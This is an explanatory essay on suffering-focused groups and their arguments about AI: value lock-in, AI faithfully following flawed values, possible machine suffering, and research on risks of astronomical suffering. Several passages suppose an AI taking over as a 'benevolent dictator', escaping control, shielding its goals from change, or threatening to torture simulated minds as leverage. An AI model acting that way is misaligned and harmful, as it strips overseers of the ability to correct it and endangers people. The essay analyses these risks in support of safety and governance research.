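The stated aim of the Algosphere Alliance's working document on technology, given in French, is to list technologies that directly or indirectly relieve suffering. The document mostly lists things that might help, including a filter that makes filthy water drinkable, psychedelic drugs for depression and cluster headaches, and Bayes Impact, a group whose founder hoped to reduce unemployment with algorithms. It also lists a 2016 article titled "AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe".

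The contributors list the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against apps that capture as much of people's attention as possible, and quote at length from an essay that accuses transhumanism of bringing in a new eugenics. They also link to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied existential risks until it closed in 2024. But they do not explain how AI might cause suffering, and no entry has a date later than 2020.

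The contributors refer readers to a separate center of interest for AI, which has its own document. Allies may have collected material on risks there, but that material would not be an official position of the Alliance.

AI is more prominent in the Algosphere Alliance's notice of its restart, which was online by March 2026. The notice's author and exact date are unclear. The organisers list "global catastrophic and existential risks (including AI)" among the network's areas of work, alongside animal welfare, food systems and governance. They opened a private community on Mighty Networks, a platform for online groups, with one space for AI and another for non-human animals. They describe the community as an experiment whose value will depend on whether members find it useful.

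No later activity seems to be public. This is weak evidence that there was none, because outsiders can read the Alliance's old working documents but not the discussions in a private community.

The organisers also do not say why a group that puts suffering first should work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. An AI that killed everyone painlessly overnight would cause an existential catastrophe with almost no suffering. Lurenbaum argues that life might start again after extinction and suffer more, which would give the Alliance one reason to care, but the organisers do not use this argument.

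Daoust's planned AI application belongs to the World Center for the Control of Excessive Suffering, not to the Alliance, and has little to do with the dangers of AI.

### Leighton's argument about AI and values

Leighton set out his main argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shortly before *The Tango of Ethics* came out in 2023. He thanked Daoust and Lurenbaum for comments on a draft, but he was presenting OPIS's plans and the argument is his own. It concerns value lock-in, which happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. It also concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

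1. Preventing extreme suffering is more urgent than creating happy lives, and some futures would be worse than a future without any sentient life.
2. AI could help to lock in a society's values, perhaps quite soon.
3. An AGI that developers design to share human values may learn those values from how people treat one another and other animals.
4. People already know enough about ethics to say which core values should last.
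5. People should therefore put compassionate values into practice now, and build them into government, before any lock-in happens.

Leighton supports the first step by arguing that filling an empty galaxy with blissful beings could wait indefinitely without harming anyone, while a person screaming in agony needs help at once. OPIS calls its version of this ethic "xNU+". "NU" stands for negative utilitarianism, which focuses on reducing suffering. The "x" restricts the priority to extreme or intense suffering, and the "+" leaves room for people to lead happy lives. OPIS holds that happiness elsewhere can't cancel out intense suffering. Classical utilitarians would disagree, but they could still accept most of Leighton's argument, because it depends mainly on the claim that a future with less extreme suffering is better.

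Leighton is at least as worried about governments causing lock-in as about machines causing it. He thinks Russia, China or even the United States could use AI to entrench a totalitarian system, and that even a partial lock-in might be hard to escape.

The claim that an AGI would learn from our conduct is the weakest part of the argument. An AGI that studied factory farming might infer that the suffering of weaker beings doesn't matter when causing it is profitable. But developers can also give a system explicit principles, and people have written a great deal against cruelty, so the AGI might learn what people say they value instead of what they do. Leighton himself says that learning bad values from our behaviour may not be the most likely outcome.

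The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* Leighton discusses at length, would object to any lock-in of today's values. He argues that the values of any time or place would be terrible in many respects if they became permanent, and that trying to lock in values through AGI could mean permanently losing control of the AGI. He would prefer to rule out lock-in openly, so that nobody feels pressure to lock in their values first and neglects safety in the process.

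Leighton replies that humanity can't count on having centuries to reflect. Values may be locked in sooner, or people may lose control of AGI anyway, so he thinks it is better to put good values in place beforehand. He considers the core principles clear enough already: extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, people have physical and emotional needs, causing harm conflicts with strong moral intuitions even when done for utilitarian reasons, and cooperation usually works better than confrontation.

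Leighton is right about the timing, since no one can guarantee the centuries MacAskill hopes for. But these principles can conflict. Suppose an AGI could end the suffering of wild animals only by killing all of them painlessly. The principle about extreme suffering seems to support this, but doing so seems to violate the one about causing harm. If developers got the balance slightly wrong, the mistake could be permanent. Leighton also doesn't say how to prevent a race to build AGI. A kind government would have as much reason to cut corners as a cruel one if it believed the first AGI would permanently set the world's values.

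The more modest part of his conclusion still holds. Giving dying patients morphine and ending the abuse of farmed animals would be good even if no AGI ever learned from either. Neither would lock anything in, so MacAskill could support both.

If an AGI did take over, Leighton would want it to be like "the most compassionate benevolent dictator", working to eradicate extreme suffering without threatening people or restricting their liberty too much, although he leaves open whether it could truly be benevolent. In its 2025 guide, *Compassionate Governance*, OPIS puts more emphasis on avoiding a takeover. It argues for trying to keep control of AI, and draws on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

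### When AI follows the wrong values

Leighton and David Veldran (2026) make the argument more clearly in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. They distinguish three ways AI could cause large-scale suffering: people could misuse it, an uncontrolled AI could pursue goals its makers did not intend, or an uncontrolled AI could faithfully follow flawed values. They think discussions of AI safety have largely overlooked the third.

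Suppose an AI that nobody can switch off runs the world's farms, and its makers have taught it that people want cheap meat. It might crowd more chickens into smaller spaces. The AI would be aligned by the usual standard, because it would be doing what its makers wanted. But if people later came to see the farms as an atrocity, they could not close them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, reaches a similar conclusion in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The group thinks aligning AI with human intentions is probably neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. Alignment isn't sufficient because people may intend terrible things or not care about side effects, and it may not be necessary, because preventing the worst outcomes could be easier than solving alignment completely.

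Under misuse, Leighton and Veldran list unemployment, workplace surveillance and addictive products alongside biological weapons and pervasive state repression. Including the milder harms probably makes the paper more useful to policymakers, who have to deal with unemployment whether or not they believe in AGI. But it also groups together problems of very different sizes. Protecting office workers from surveillance software would require different policies from preventing the torture of trillions of digital minds.

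They make four recommendations: prioritise preventing suffering in AI governance and development, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. Human control would help most against an AI with flawed values, because people could change the values later. It would do little against misuse, for example by a dictator whose AI obeys every order. Preventing misuse depends on the control being responsible, which is harder to enforce than control itself.

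The effects on suffering would also be difficult to assess, because OPIS's metrics depend on people rating their own suffering. Chickens can't give such ratings, and a chatbot can produce a rating whether or not it feels anything.

### Could AI systems themselves suffer?

Leighton says that any being able to suffer deserves moral concern, including artificial ones. He finds it puzzling that MacAskill treats the moral status of different beings as an unsolved question. But the question is harder than Leighton suggests, because even if everyone agreed that all suffering matters, they would still have to find out which machines, if any, can suffer.

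Leighton and Veldran think AI systems might suffer as a by-product of other objectives or as part of a conflict. For example, an AI might threaten to torture simulated people unless a rival gave in.

Artificial suffering could occur on an alarming scale. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning of an "explosion" of such suffering. Developers can copy software and run it very fast. If a company ran a million copies of a continuously suffering program at 100 times the speed of human thought, those copies might go through 100 million years of suffering in one calendar year. This assumes that faster processing means more experience, which nobody knows, and that each copy is one subject. On the second assumption, the paper cites David Chalmers's recent work on how many subjects a single AI system supports.

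Metzinger thinks artificial suffering requires several conditions, so developers could eliminate the risk by reliably preventing any one of them. That would be much easier than preventing all of them, but it would work only if his account of suffering is correct.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that concern for hypothetical AI minds should not distract from accountability for biased systems that harm people today. This is a reasonable warning about priorities, but it doesn't show that machines will never suffer. It also applies only partly to Leighton and Veldran, who write at length about harms to humans and animals.

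### How serious are s-risks?

Many of the scenarios that worry Leighton would count as s-risks only if they caused far more suffering than anything in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes three ways in which this might happen:

- **Incidental:** suffering is a side effect of another goal. A civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution without caring that the simulated animals suffer.
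- **Agential:** someone causes suffering on purpose. A vengeful dictator might gain control of powerful technology, or an AI might carry out a threat.
- **Natural:** suffering occurs without anyone causing it. A civilisation might find wild animals starving on other planets and leave them to it, as people mostly do on Earth.

AI could make the incidental and agential routes more dangerous because it could pursue one goal consistently and at enormous scale, and prevent people from interfering.

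Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both severity and probability. On severity, they start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered it worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. They think a civilisation could similarly suffer a fate worse than extinction.

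They illustrate this by counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as –1 and non-existence as 0. A world with 4 billion happy people and 6 billion unhappy ones then scores –2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. But a classical utilitarian might tolerate such a world if it led to enough happy lives later.

Even if only a small share of a very large population suffered, the total suffering would be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in hellish conditions, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

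Their claim about probability is more doubtful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which takes s-risks seriously, concedes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Both claims could be true, because Sotala and Gloor include futures in which most people live well and a small fraction suffer terribly. But it would be a mistake to combine the probability of these milder futures with the severity of a universe in which nearly everyone is in agony.

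It is also unclear whether anyone can do much about s-risks. A campaign that succeeds today might have no effect in a thousand years, or even the opposite effect. The Center replies that people don't need to predict the next thousand years if the world is about to enter a state that will last that long. An AI that protected its goals from any change could create such a state, so influencing the goals it starts with might be enough. Leighton's argument about lock-in relies on similar reasoning. But the Center admits that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states would lead to more suffering.

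The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on s-risks. That could mean a newcomer would find easy, important work that nobody has done yet. But 80,000 Hours also says it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than in its top-priority problems.

### What dedicated research looks like

*Risks of astronomical suffering*, an online reference entry, identifies two organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, as focusing mainly on s-risk research. They ask narrower questions than OPIS usually does.

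The Center on Long-Term Risk favours research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict with other AIs. It also recommends work on "near misses", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. A near miss could be worse than a complete failure, because an AI that cared about keeping people alive but not about their pain might keep them alive in misery, whereas one that didn't care about them at all might kill them. The Center also sees value in broader work closer to what OPIS does, such as promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering, but warns that broad efforts influence many things at once and so could backfire.

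The Center for Reducing Suffering focuses more on policy. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026), it proposes a field in which researchers would compare problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how little attention they get. Researchers would also examine policies that governments support for other reasons. For example, they might ask whether a treaty on military AI would prevent AI systems from threatening mass torture as well as from starting wars.

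A study of animals in AI governance, also featured on the Center's website, found that policymakers and others systematically exclude animals' interests. They rarely mention animals, and when they do, they usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. This gives Leighton and Veldran some evidence for their claim about moral blind spots, at least for animals.

OPIS and the Center on Long-Term Risk differ most over how much to aim for. Leighton thinks that people who hope to shape the future on a cosmic scale should try to prevent all extreme suffering, not just reduce s-risks. The Center thinks it is more promising to focus on the worst outcomes, because some futures could be far worse than a typical one. Leighton's view would favor research on a government that leaves nobody in agony, while the Center's would favor research on how to stop two AIs from carrying out threats against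 each other.
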